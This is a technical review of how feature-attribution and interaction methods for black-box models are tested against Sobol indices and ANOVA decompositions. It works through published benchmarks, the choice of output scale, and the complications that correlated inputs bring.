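Matching the correct mean dimension is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the right inputs interact. Swapping x1 and x2 in the Ishigami formula moves the interaction to the pair {2, 3} but leaves the mean dimension at 1.244. A function with main effects and a single three-way interaction has the same mean dimension if the interaction accounts for 12.2% of the variance. In *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, the thesis that includes this experiment, Hahn (2022) acknowledges that the mean dimension is a single number and does not identify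 the important interactions. A low prediction error would rule out both alternatives. With three inputs, reporting all seven component variances would also be easy.

Hahn and colleagues also found that the estimate approached 1.24 with only about 200 samples, and took this as a sign that the network learns the original function. This is fairly weak evidence, because they estimated the mean dimension from the same number of pairs, and with 200 pairs the sampling error is roughly 0.1.

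Liu, Leifsson and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network-Based Sequential Global Sensitivity Analysis Algorithm*, compared individual indices instead. Their function was x1 + x2·x3², with x1 uniform from 0 to 1,000, x2 from 0 to 100 and x3 from 0 to 10. They added training samples until the network's indices stopped changing, at 200 samples, and reported that these indices were within about 2% of the true ones.

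The "true" values are Monte Carlo estimates from 1,000 sampled points, although this function is simple enough to calculate the exact indices by hand. The exact first-order index of x2 is 0.233. The estimates are 0.279 for the true function and 0.275 for the network, both almost 20% too high. Their close agreement shows that the network resembles the function, but not that either set of indices is correct. Both estimates may share a sampling error, which an exact reference would have revealed.

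### Networks built by hand

A network whose weights we choose ourselves has no training error. Zhang and colleagues built such networks for images, since they consider designing the data alone insufficient. Their main network identifies the most common foreground colour in an image. Its first part detects whole numbers with the function

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

which is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting I_{>5} from I_{>4} gives a detector for exactly 5. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, recognise a colour. The remaining layers count the pixels of each colour, and the largest count determines the class. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and every pixel of a foreground colour is equally relevant by design.

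Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the test only when the baseline was the actual background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed with the common default of black, (0, 0, 0). DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Bad training cannot explain these failures. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones, so passing the test does not show that a method works in general.

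The same approach works for some of the test functions in earlier sections. If x1 and x2 are −1 or +1, their product is

x1·x2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − 1

so two hidden neurons compute two-way parity without error. The interaction accounts for all of the variance, in the network as in the formula. Multiplying the result by x3 in the same way gives three-way parity.

However, the network and the formula agree only on the four possible inputs, and some attribution methods also evaluate points between them. At the point (1, 1), integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns 1/2 to each input for the product. It assigns 1 to each input for the network, because the network's output at the baseline is −1 instead of 0. Both attributions are exact for the function they explain. Zero prediction error on the input distribution therefore guarantees the same Sobol indices, but not the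 same attributions from a method that evaluates points outside that distribution.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a related problem by making their network respond unpredictably to colours outside the design. They ranked attribution methods by a popular metric that inserts pixels in order of importance and records the output. The rank correlation between this ranking and the one from the known mechanism was 0.42 for the original network and 0.02 for the unpredictable one.

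### The scale of the output

In the colour-counting network, the score for each colour is a sum over pixels. If we treat each pixel as one input and draw the pixels independently from the designed colours, the scores have no interactions. The network then converts the scores into class probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the effect of each pixel depend on all the others. Whether the network has interactions therefore depends on whether we explain the scores or the probabilities.

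The simplest example is exp(x1 + x2) with independent standard normal inputs. It equals exp(x1)·exp(x2), so x2 changes the effect of x1. Each main effect accounts for 27% of the variance and the interaction for the other 46%. The logarithm of this function is x1 + x2, which has no interaction. Adding a constant to the output or multiplying it by a nonzero constant leaves the Sobol indices unchanged, but nonlinear transformations generally don't.

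Classifiers have the same problem, because they convert a score called the logit into a probability. Suppose that x1 and x2 are fair bits (0 or 1) and the logit is 4x1 + 4x2 − 6, which is additive. The probability is 0.002 if both bits are 0, 0.119 if one of them is 1, and 0.881 if both are. This is close to the AND function, and the interaction accounts for 21% of the variance of the probability. A method that assigns zero interaction to x1 and x2 is therefore correct only if it is tested against the logit.

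Neither scale is the true one, so a benchmark has to specify which output it uses and compute both the reference values and the prediction error on that scale. A network's R² of 0.99 for the logarithm of a house price does not bound the indices of the price itself.

Published results are on different scales. Hoyt and Owen analysed the scores before the softmax, while Hahn and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the true class's probability for their image classifiers, so the mean dimensions from the two studies are not directly comparable. Oh explains the probability of whichever class the model predicts for each input. With three or more classes, averaging squared attributions over all inputs would then mix several functions, because the explained class changes between inputs. To compare attributions with Sobol indices, we should choose one class and explain its output at every input.

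## Experiments that compare attributions with known interactions

To compare an attribution with a Sobol index, we need to know whether both describe the same part of the same function on the same scale. The attributions in published experiments often differ from the Sobol indices in at least one of these respects.

### Matching the scale on the Ishigami function

Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt made the most direct comparison. They estimated the Sobol variances of the Ishigami function with b = 0.1 and computed its Faith-Shap scores with the Python package shapiq. They again used a sample of 100 points. The Faith-Shap scores look quite different from the variances but are very close to the mean absolute values of the same components.

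| Inputs | Exact component variance | Exact mean absolute component | Reported Faith-Shap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4.346 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| x2 | 6.125 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| {1, 3} | 3.374 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

This is expected because the Ishigami function has no three-way interaction, so exact Faith-Shap scores for single inputs and pairs equal its Sobol components. The main effect of x1 is 2.948·sin x1, and |sin x1| averages 2/π, so the mean absolute score is 1.88. The main effect of x2 is −3.5·cos(2x2), which gives a mean absolute score of 2.23. The interaction between x1 and x3 is 0.1·(x3⁴ − π⁴/5)·sin x1. Since |x3⁴ − π⁴/5| averages 20.85, the mean absolute score for this pair is 0.1·20.85·2/π = 1.33.

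Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt define the global score as a plain average of the local scores. Signed components average to zero, so they presumably took absolute values first. Averaging the squared local scores instead would have given the variances. The two methods therefore agree on this function, apart from the small false scores.

The 0.24 for x3 is probably sampling error, as are the two scores of 0.15 for the null pairs. The 0.24 is not a share of x3's interaction with x1, because ordinary SHAP values, which include half of that interaction, would give 0.66. If the software had used the same background points for every set of inputs, x2 would have cancelled out of both null pairs and their scores would have been zero. The software therefore probably drew new background points for each set, or explained a fitted model rather than the formula.

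The scale also affects how serious these errors look. A false score of 0.15 is 11% of the score for {1, 3}. But if the errors are roughly normal, a mean absolute value of 0.15 corresponds to a variance of about 0.035, which is 1% of the variance for {1, 3}. A cut-off chosen for one scale therefore can't be used on the other.

### Using a trained network's own decomposition

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared interaction scores with the ANOVA decomposition of trained networks. The reference value for each pair of inputs is the square root of the pair's component variance in the network, not of its superset variance. This makes it a Sobol quantity, at least when the inputs are independent.

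The paper's own method, ORACLE, divides the range of each input into a few bins and fits tables of main effects and pair effects to the network's outputs by least squares. It then centres the tables so that each row and column sums to zero, and scores each pair by the root-mean-square of its table. The paper compares ORACLE with five methods from the SHAP family: Faith-Shap, the sampling schemes SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ, and interaction versions of KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP.

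The experiments used three tabular datasets. One was synthetic, with five inputs of −1 or +1 and a formula that contains only main effects and pairwise interactions. The others were Airfoil, which has five measured inputs for predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section, and kin8nm, a robot-arm dataset with eight inputs. The experiments also used eight features extracted from an image network and eight from a text network.

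The table gives each method's NDCG@5. This ranking measure adds up the reference strengths of the five pairs the method ranks highest, with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the best possible total.

| Data | ORACLE | Faith-Shap | SHAP-IQ | SVARM-IQ | KernelSHAP | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.998 | 0.947 | 1.000 | 0.869 |
| Airfoil | 0.909 | 0.732 | 0.764 | 0.671 | 0.799 | 0.746 |
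| kin8nm | 0.992 | 0.613 | 0.812 | 0.831 | 0.945 | 0.808 |
| Image features | 0.719 | 0.899 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.824 | 0.926 |
| Text features | 0.812 | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.894 | 0.965 | 0.918 |

Even a random order gets a fairly high NDCG, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. For ten pairs whose strengths fall evenly from 10 to 1, a random order would average 0.65. The differences between methods are also uncertain. Kim and colleagues write that ORACLE's confidence intervals on Airfoil are consistently above those of the other methods, but in their table ORACLE's interval (0.69 to 1.00) overlaps KernelSHAP's (0.59 to 1.00).

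ORACLE's advantage may be mostly a matter of definition, because it estimates the same quantity that serves as the reference, while the SHAP-family methods estimate something else. Faith-Shap, for example, adds half of each three-way component to the score of every pair inside it, so even exact scores could rank the pairs differently from the reference. In an additional test on Airfoil, a variant that averages the network's outputs separately for each pair, and so follows the reference definition more closely, scored 0.986, higher than the full ORACLE.

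I think this objection is right about what the experiment tests, but it doesn't explain all of the results. The synthetic formula has no interactions larger than pairs, so exact Faith-Shap scores would match the reference for any network that had learned the formula well. The 0.887 must then come mostly from sampling error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the SHAP-family methods a fixed sampling budget. Five inputs have only 32 subsets, so they could easily have computed the exact scores and separated the two explanations. On the image and text features, ORACLE ranked the pairs worst despite estimating the right quantity, probably because its bins are too coarse for those features. The number of bins also matters on Airfoil, where increasing it from five to nine lowered the NDCG from 0.98 to 0.85.

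Kim and colleagues prove that the components of the reference decomposition are orthogonal without stating that orthogonality requires independent inputs. The synthetic inputs meet this condition, but measured inputs like those in Airfoil rarely do.

The additive function x1 + x2 illustrates what can go wrong. Suppose both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. Then E[f | x1] = (1 + ρ)·x1, and likewise for x2, so their formula for the pair gives

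x1 + x2 − (1 + ρ)·x1 − (1 + ρ)·x2 = −ρ·(x1 + x2)

The variance of this supposed interaction is ρ² times the variance of the function. With a correlation of 0.5, the reference would attribute 25% of the variance to an interaction that doesn't exist. ORACLE's least-squares fit would correctly attribute almost none to it, and would score lower as a result. This may be another reason the simpler variant did better on Airfoil.

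Kim and colleagues also compared the sizes of the scores with the reference strengths using Lin's concordance coefficient, which equals 1 only if the two match in value as well as in order. On the synthetic data, ORACLE reached 0.64 and the other methods only 0.03 to 0.07. For inputs of −1 and +1, every pair component has the form c·x_j·x_k, whose absolute value is always |c|. Its mean absolute value therefore equals its root-mean-square, so a difference between these two measures can't explain the results. ORACLE should be exact here, so its 0.64 suggests that some scores or reference values were on different scales.

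Kim and colleagues' measure of whether a method finds the peaks of an interaction is also meaningless on the synthetic data, because |c| is the same everywhere and so there are no peaks. ORACLE scored 0 on this measure, which they wrongly attribute to the interactions being concentrated on a few points.

### Ranking pairs against a formula

An older approach lists the pairs of inputs that interact in a formula and checks whether a method ranks them above the other pairs, without computing variances. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) tested Neural Interaction Detection this way. The method infers interactions from the weights of a trained network. Inputs can interact only if they enter a common hidden neuron, so at each first-layer neuron the method scores a set of inputs by multiplying the smallest of their weights into that neuron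 by the neuron's influence on the output.

They tested it on ten synthetic functions of ten inputs, which later work reused. The first of them, which Hooker had introduced in 2004, is

π^(x1·x2)·√(2x3) − arcsin(x4) + log(x3 + x5) − (x9/x10)·√(x7/x8) − x2·x7

Eleven of the formula's 45 variable pairs interact, and x6 has no effect. The list of pairs is exact, but it does not distinguish strong interactions from barely noticeable ones. Calculating the component variances for such formulas, at least numerically, would have been a natural next step.

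Oh makes part of this comparison. The benchmark has eight scenarios, each with eight inputs uniform on [0, 1]. The scenarios are an additive function, a function with one interacting pair, one with a negative interaction coefficient, one with two interacting pairs, XOR, a three-way product, an interaction that switches on only when a third input is high, and the one-pair function with two correlated inputs. Oh computed attributions for both the true functions and three kinds of model fitted to 3,000 noisy samples, at 20 points for each of five random seeds.

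The main measure is precision@k, the share of the k highest-ranked pairs that really interact, where k is the number of interacting pairs. For the simpler products, Oh also compared the scores with c·(x_i − μ_i)(x_j − μ_j), where c is the coefficient and μ_i and μ_j are the means. With independent inputs, this is the pair's ANOVA component at that point, and the pair's Sobol index is the variance of that component divided by the total variance of the output.

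| Method | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII, at single points | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| Oh's own pair score, at single points | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| Friedman's H², over all points | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.152 |

The precisions are averages over the seven scenarios that contain an interaction. On the true functions, k-SII had a correlation of 0.982 with the exact components, and its scores for null pairs were zero. On the neural networks, its largest score for a null pair averaged 0.022 standard deviations of the output.

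The drop from 1.000 to 0.948 may not be an error of k-SII. In the one-pair scenario, x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4, the correct local interaction is 5·(x3 − 1/2)(x4 − 1/2), which is zero whenever either input is at its mean. At about 10% of points, its magnitude is below 0.022 standard deviations of the function, so a tiny false interaction in the network can outrank it. When Oh averaged the scores over the points, both k-SII and Oh's own score ranked the true pairs first in every scenario and for every kind of model.

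### Why Friedman's H² failed on the networks

Friedman's H² did much worse than the other methods, and Oh does not explain why. The likely reason is the way it normalises its scores. It takes the part of a pair's joint partial dependence that the two separate partial dependences do not explain, and divides its mean square by that of the joint partial dependence. With independent inputs this is

H²_ij = σ_ij² / (σ_i² + σ_j² + σ_ij²)

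The denominator contains only the variance due to these two inputs, not the variance of the whole function.

For 5·x3·x4, each main effect has variance 25/48 and the interaction has variance 25/144, so H² is 1/7, or 0.143. The inputs x5 to x8 have no effect on this function, but a fitted network will usually give them some small effect. If the main effects of x5 and x6 and their interaction all have the same variance in the network, their H² is 1/3, however small that variance is. Ranking pairs by H² would then place x5 and x6, which don't interact in the true function, above x3 and x4, the only pair that does.

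Oh's results fit this explanation. H² was perfect on the true function, where unused inputs have no accidental effects. After averaging, k-SII ranked every true pair first on the networks, so the networks did contain the true interactions, and these were larger than the false ones.

The average precision of 0.152 also fits this explanation. In the XOR scenario, the interacting inputs have no main effects, so their H² is 1 and should still identify them despite the division. Seven scenarios with five seeds each make 35 runs. If H² found the XOR pair in all five XOR runs, and in the other 30 runs found only one of three pairs in a single run, its average precision would be (5 + 1/3)/35 = 0.152. Other combinations give the same average, so this isn't proof, but I think the division is very likely the main cause.

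H² performed perfectly on the random forests, so the failure is not inevitable. The forests' largest false interactions were bigger than those of the networks, at 0.033 standard deviations according to k-SII. If the explanation is right, interactions between unused inputs must have been weak in the forests relative to the main effects of those inputs.

An easy remedy is to divide by the variance of the whole function. The true pair in the one-pair scenario then gets 0.126, while the error bound for fitted networks limits every null pair to at most 0.01 if R² is 0.99.

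### Equal interactions with opposite logic

A correct interaction value can still leave out what a user wants to know. Oh compares an OR function at a point where both inputs are high with an AND function at a point where x1 is high and x2 is low. Each input is high half of the time, so with random replacement the interaction is −0.25 in both cases, as in the earlier example with fair bits. The value therefore doesn't show whether x1 is redundant, as it is under OR, or has its effect blocked by the low x2, as it does under AND.

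The main effect of x1 is also +0.25 in both cases. Only the main effect of x2 differs, at +0.25 under OR and −0.25 under AND. The complete local decomposition therefore distinguishes the two cases, but the interaction alone does not.

Oh confirmed this on fitted models. A simple set of rules that used only an input's own k-SII value and its pair value identified none of the redundant or blocked cases and was about 50% accurate overall. Adding the summed attribution of all the other inputs raised accuracy to between 88% and 91%. A benchmark that scores only pairs would miss this difference.

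In the scenario with correlated inputs, Oh also tested conditional removal, which draws replacements from training rows similar to the point being explained. Precision was perfect on the true function. On fitted models it was 0.79 for the random forest and 0.84 for both XGBoost and the network, and Oh reports that marginal removal found the true pair more accurately. One plausible reason is that similar rows contain similar values, so replacing an input changes the output less and the interaction is harder to distinguish from the model's errors.

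### References that are not Sobol quantities

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 random formulas with up to 1,024 inputs and interactions of up to three inputs. They drew the inputs independently and uniformly from [−1, 1]. As ground truth, they used the value of each term as written in the formula, which is generally not an ANOVA component. For example, x1²·x2² counts entirely as an interaction, although main effects account for 5/7 of its variance.

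A method such as SHAP gives no score for the interaction {1, 2}, so the researchers compared each interaction with the sum of its inputs' scores. When terms shared inputs, the researchers pooled those terms. SHAP did best, but every method's errors grew with the number of inputs and with the number and order of the interactions. The researchers concluded that all of the methods eventually fail, especially with interactions.

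I don't think the experiment supports this for SHAP. After the pooling, no two groups share an input, so the function is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Exact SHAP values within a group always add up to that group's value minus its mean, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the mean back. Exact SHAP values would therefore have no error, regardless of the interactions. The errors they measured must come from KernelSHAP's approximation, which gets harder with more inputs.

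Their results on real data are consistent with this. The average cosine distance between SHAP's explanations and the reference was at most 0.003 on three tabular datasets, but 0.049 on small images with 120 pixels. Because of the pooling, they also could not test how SHAP divides an interaction. A method that assigned all of x1·x2 to x1 would get the same score as one that split it equally.

Partial dependence leaves interactions out by design, so its distances on real data, which ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, partly reflect a mismatch between the method and the reference. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because LIME (which fits a linear model around each point) produced explanations for only 39% of the synthetic models, while SHAP did so for 91%. Carmichael and Scheirer note that LIME seemed to improve with more inputs only because it succeeded on the simpler models.

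Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built networks by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did for images. In their interaction test, a number x has weight w1 if a category c is 0 and weight w2 if c is 1. The output for one such pair is

w1·x + (w2 − w1)·c·x

They obtain the reference by setting inputs to zero in a fixed order, x and then c. Setting x to zero removes the whole output, so x gets all the attribution. In another test, where one input cancels another, they remove the category first, so the category gets the interaction.

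Each of these references corresponds to one of the orders that SHAP averages over. Exact SHAP values with a zero baseline give half of the interaction to each input, and this benchmark counts that as an error. The mean squared errors for the interaction test were:

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 |
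| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME (linear regression) | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Integrated gradients do better than Shapley values in the first column only because the hand-built network evidently behaves differently from the formula above when c is between 0 and 1, which never happens in the data. For the formula itself, integrated gradients would split the interaction equally, as Shapley values do. On the trained network, their advantage disappears.

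KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same values, so the gap between them must be approximation error. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's poor results to its linear surrogate model. I think too few sampled subsets are a more likely cause, since the linear regression gives exact Shapley values when it includes all subsets.

For AND and OR, they use another rule, which divides the change in output equally among the inputs that differ from a reference point. The reference point depends on the output. None of these reference attributions is a Sobol quantity, but they are still useful for catching bugs. Lee and colleagues found one in the DeepLIFT implementation of Captum, a popular attribution library.

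### What the measures test

The studies also differ in how they score a match, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, the exact superset indices for the pairs {1, 3}, {1, 2} and {2, 3} of the Ishigami function are 0.244, 0 and 0. A method that reports 0.122, 0 and 0 and one that reports 0.244, 0.1 and 0.1 both have a precision@1 of 1, because both rank {1, 3} first. But the first underestimates the true interaction by half, and the second reports two interactions that don't exist.

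| Measure | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@k, AUROC, NDCG | Ranking of pairs | Wrong sizes, and false interactions smaller than the true ones |
| Correlation with the exact component | Pattern across points | A constant factor in the scores |
| Concordance coefficient | Size as well as pattern | Which pairs cause a disagreement |
| Largest score of a null pair | False interactions | Missed interactions |
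| Cosine distance | Relative sizes within one explanation | A constant factor in the scores |
| Mean squared error | Exact values | Whether the method is wrong or only defined differently |

Precision is also a stricter ranking measure than AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair ranks above a randomly chosen null pair. With eight inputs there are 28 pairs. If only one interacts and a method ranks it second, the AUROC is 26/27, or 0.96, but precision@1 is 0. This is probably why Oh's own pair score has an AUROC of 0.955 on the neural networks but a precision of 0.856.

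None of the ranking measures works for an additive function, which has no interacting pairs to rank, so Oh reports the largest false score separately for the additive scenario. For k-SII it was zero on the true function, 0.012 standard deviations on the neural network and 0.042 on the random forest. A method that always returned zero would do better, so this test has to be combined with a measure of interaction size on functions with interactions. With Sobol indices as the reference, the same scores can be used for both tests if we first convert them into shares of variance and use the method's own weights.

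## Correlated inputs

The reference values so far assume independent inputs, but the inputs of real models are often correlated. Older patients, for example, tend to have higher blood pressure. We can still compute first-order and total indices for such inputs. S_i is the variance of E[f | x_i], and T_i is the average variance that remains in f once we know every input except x_i, both divided by Var f. But these two indices no longer separate main effects from interactions.

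### How the indices mislead

Let x1 and x2 be standard normal with correlation ρ. Given x1, the other input x2 has mean ρ·x1 and variance 1 − ρ². For the additive function f = x1 + x2 this gives:

- Var f = 2 + 2ρ
- E[f | x1] = (1 + ρ)·x1, so S_1 = (1 + ρ)²/(2 + 2ρ) = (1 + ρ)/2
- the variance left in f once we know x2 is 1 − ρ², so T_1 = (1 − ρ²)/(2 + 2ρ) = (1 − ρ)/2

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive these indices for any two coefficients and variances. At ρ = 0.5, S_1 is 0.75 and T_1 is 0.25, so the main effect of x1 seems larger than its total effect. At ρ = −0.5 the two values swap. The difference T_1 − S_1 is then 0.5, which for independent inputs would mean that half of the variance comes from an interaction, but this function has none.

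The product f = x1·x2 goes wrong in the opposite direction. Its variance is 1 + ρ², and E[f | x1] = ρ·x1², which has variance 2ρ². Therefore

S_1 = 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²) and T_1 = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9, S_1 is 0.90, so someone who looked only at first-order indices would take an interaction for a main effect.

| Function | ρ | S_1 | T_1 | T_1 − S_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
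| x1 + x2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| x1·x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1·x2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| x1·x2 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The mean dimension also can't be read as an average interaction size when inputs are correlated. The total indices of x1 + x2 add up to 1 − ρ, which is 0.5 at ρ = 0.5, but the average size of nonempty sets of inputs must be at least 1.

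### Where the covariances come from

The proof that the components are orthogonal fails when inputs are correlated, so the variance of the sum then includes covariances between components.

For x1 + x2, the usual formula gives main effects of (1 + ρ)·x1 and (1 + ρ)·x2, plus the false interaction −ρ·(x1 + x2) that also distorted the reference values in the ORACLE experiments. At ρ = 0.5, the variances of these three terms are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75. They add up to 5.25, but the variance of the function is only 3 because the covariances between the terms contribute −2.25.

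Subtracting explained variances has the same problem. With independent inputs, the variance of a pair's component is the variance both inputs explain together minus what each explains alone. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that with dependent inputs this subtraction gives the component's variance plus the covariances between all pairs of different components that together involve exactly those two inputs. For x1 + x2 at ρ = 0.5, it gives 3 − 2.25 − 2.25 = −1.5, a negative variance. As a share of Var f, the result is −ρ for every correlation ρ.

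### An unused input with a large effect

Fumagalli and colleagues repeated their experiment on the function 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 with correlated inputs. All four inputs, including the unused x4, were standard normal, and every pair had the same correlation, set to 0, 0.5 or 0.9. They fitted a linear model with the correct terms, so model error was negligible, and explained the model's prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1).

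With conditional removal and a correlation of 0.9, they found that all four inputs had equally high pure effects, while the full effects were small. We can calculate the exact values from the formula:

| Conditional removal | ρ | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pure effect | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Pure effect | 0.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.37 |
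| Full effect | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Full effect | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Full effect | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 |

The pure effect of x4 is large because x4 = 1 makes it likely that the other inputs are also close to 1. The same correlation shrinks the full effects. If we remove x1, the three remaining inputs predict its value almost perfectly, so the expected output hardly changes. SHAP averages over both situations. With conditional removal it assigns 1.68 to x4, almost a quarter of the 7.1 by which the output exceeds its mean.

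Marginal removal assigns x4 exactly zero at every correlation. The formula and the data are the same in both cases, so the disagreement comes entirely from the removal rule.

### Sampling from the product of the marginals

The simplest fix is to ignore the correlation: we draw each input independently from its own distribution, then compute the standard decomposition. The results from the earlier sections apply again, so x1 + x2 has no interaction and x1·x2 is all interaction.

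One drawback is that the indices no longer describe the variance of the output in the real population. For x1 + x2 at ρ = 0.5, they divide a variance of 2 instead of the population variance of 3.

A more serious problem is that we have to evaluate the network on unrealistic inputs. At ρ = 0.9, the difference x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the data, but 1.41 if we draw the inputs independently. In about 34% of the independent draws, the difference is more than three of the data's standard deviations from zero, compared with only 0.3% of the data. The network was trained on almost no examples like these, so its outputs for them are partly accidental.

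Correlation matters for interactions in particular, because a network can fit correlated data well without learning the interaction. Suppose the test function is x1·x2, the inputs have a correlation of 0.99, and a network has learned x1² instead. Its R² on test data is 0.99, because x1 and x2 are almost equal. When the inputs are drawn independently, however, the test function is pure interaction and the network has none, so an attribution that reports no interaction for this network is correct. The bound on a fitted network's indices doesn't help, because the R² of 0.99 holds only for the correlated data.

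Many software implementations replace all removed inputs with values from the same row of a background dataset, which preserves the correlations among those inputs. For example, if the model is x1·x2·x3 and only x2 and x3 are correlated, removing both this way gives an average output of x1·E[x2·x3] = ρ·x1, so x1 gets a main effect with variance ρ². Under the product of the marginals, x1 has no main effect. To match that distribution, we can shuffle each column of the background dataset separately.

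### Hierarchically orthogonal decompositions

Another fix keeps the real input distribution and changes the definition of the components. Charles Stone developed the idea in 1994, and Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem in 2007. It requires each f_u to be orthogonal to every function of fewer inputs from u, rather than requiring all components to be orthogonal to each other. The component f_12 must therefore be uncorrelated with any function of x1 alone or x2 alone, but f_1 and f_2 may be correlated. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) shows that the components solve a coupled system of equations, so we can't compute them one at a time, starting with the smallest sets of inputs.

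Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, prove that the decomposition exists and is unique if, for every split of the inputs into two groups, the joint density is at least some fixed positive fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. Correlated normal inputs fail this condition because some combinations of extreme values are too rare. For two normal inputs with a correlation strictly between −1 and 1, though, we can still find the components directly.

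For x1 + x2 they are simply x1 and x2, and the false interaction disappears. For x1·x2, the main effects turn out to be a·(x1² − 1) and a·(x2² − 1). The interaction must average to zero given x1, which requires

ρ·(x1² − 1) − a·(x1² − 1) − a·ρ²·(x1² − 1) = 0

and therefore a = ρ/(1 + ρ²). The interaction's share of the variance is then

((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))²

This is 1 for independent inputs, 0.36 at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.011 at ρ = 0.9.

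The last number, 0.011, is correct as a measure of the share of output variance that no additive function could reproduce on these data. It is small because x1 and x2 are nearly equal, which makes x1·x2 nearly the same as the additive function (x1² + x2²)/2. The number is useful for judging whether an additive model would predict well, but not for determining whether the network multiplies x1 by x2.

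For a benchmark, the most useful property of this decomposition is that it assigns no interaction to a pair of inputs that don't interact in the function. If a function is a sum of terms and no term contains both i and j, then each term has a decomposition that uses only its own inputs. The sum of these decompositions is a decomposition of the whole function. Because the decomposition is unique, this is the only one, and it has no component that contains both i and j. By the same argument, an input that the function doesn't use gets no component. The usual formula with conditional averages has neither property when inputs are correlated.

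### The explicit solutions of 2026

Ferrere and colleagues recently gave the first explicit formula for these components that allows general dependence between inputs, provided the inputs are continuous. They start with products of polynomials that each average to zero over the range of their input, and divide each product by the joint density of the inputs involved. The division makes the functions hierarchically orthogonal, meaning that each one is orthogonal to any function of a smaller subset of its inputs. Averaging over the data multiplies by the density, which cancels the division and leaves an unweighted integral of a polynomial over an input that the smaller subset doesn't contain. This integral is zero.

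A simple case is two inputs between −1 and 1 with density (1 + c·x1·x2)/4, whose correlation is c/3. The function

x1·x2 / (1 + c·x1·x2)

is a pure interaction for these inputs, while x1·x2 itself is not unless c = 0. A benchmark can therefore choose the components first and add them up to get a test function, instead of choosing a formula and then trying to decompose it.

Ferrere and colleagues built a test function of this kind with three inputs, one of them unused. Five existing explanation methods, including KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, closely matched the exact main effects and attributed almost nothing to the unused input. The test was easy because the correlation between the inputs was only 1/6, and this family of densities allows at most 1/3. The comparison also covered only main effects, although the function has an interaction.

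The theory applies only when the inputs are bounded and their density is never close to zero, so it doesn't cover strongly correlated data. Real data also require estimating the densities, and Ferrere and colleagues leave the statistical error of their estimator for future work.

The categorical case is more complete. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division by the probability of the inputs involved, and solves a system of linear equations to obtain the components. This method works for any form of dependence between the inputs. An ordinary computer can solve the full system when there are up to about 10,000 possible input combinations.

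The solution is unique only if every combination of categories can occur. If two bits are always equal, we can attribute the whole output to either one without changing any prediction. If the combination (1, 1) never occurs, main effects alone can reproduce any function of the two bits, so AND and OR no longer have identifiable interactions. In such cases, the algorithm picks one solution by adding functions of fewer inputs first and leaving out redundant ones.

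This choice can exclude an input that the formula uses. One of their test functions is the sign of x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3, where x3 is always equal to x2. The algorithm gives x3 no component because x2 comes first in the order. An attribution that gave part of the effect to x3 would disagree with this decomposition without being wrong about the function.

Two-way parity is a good test function under all of these definitions. Suppose the bits are coded as −1 and +1, with equal probabilities and correlation ρ. Since x1² is always 1, E[x1·x2 | x1] = ρ·x1² = ρ, a constant. Parity therefore has no main effects at any correlation short of ±1.

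| Interaction as a share of variance | x1 + x2, ρ = −0.5 | x1·x2 (normal), ρ = 0.9 | Two-way parity, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T_1 − S_1 | 0.50 | −0.79 | 1 |
| Component from conditional averages | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Product of the marginals | 0 | 1 | 1 |
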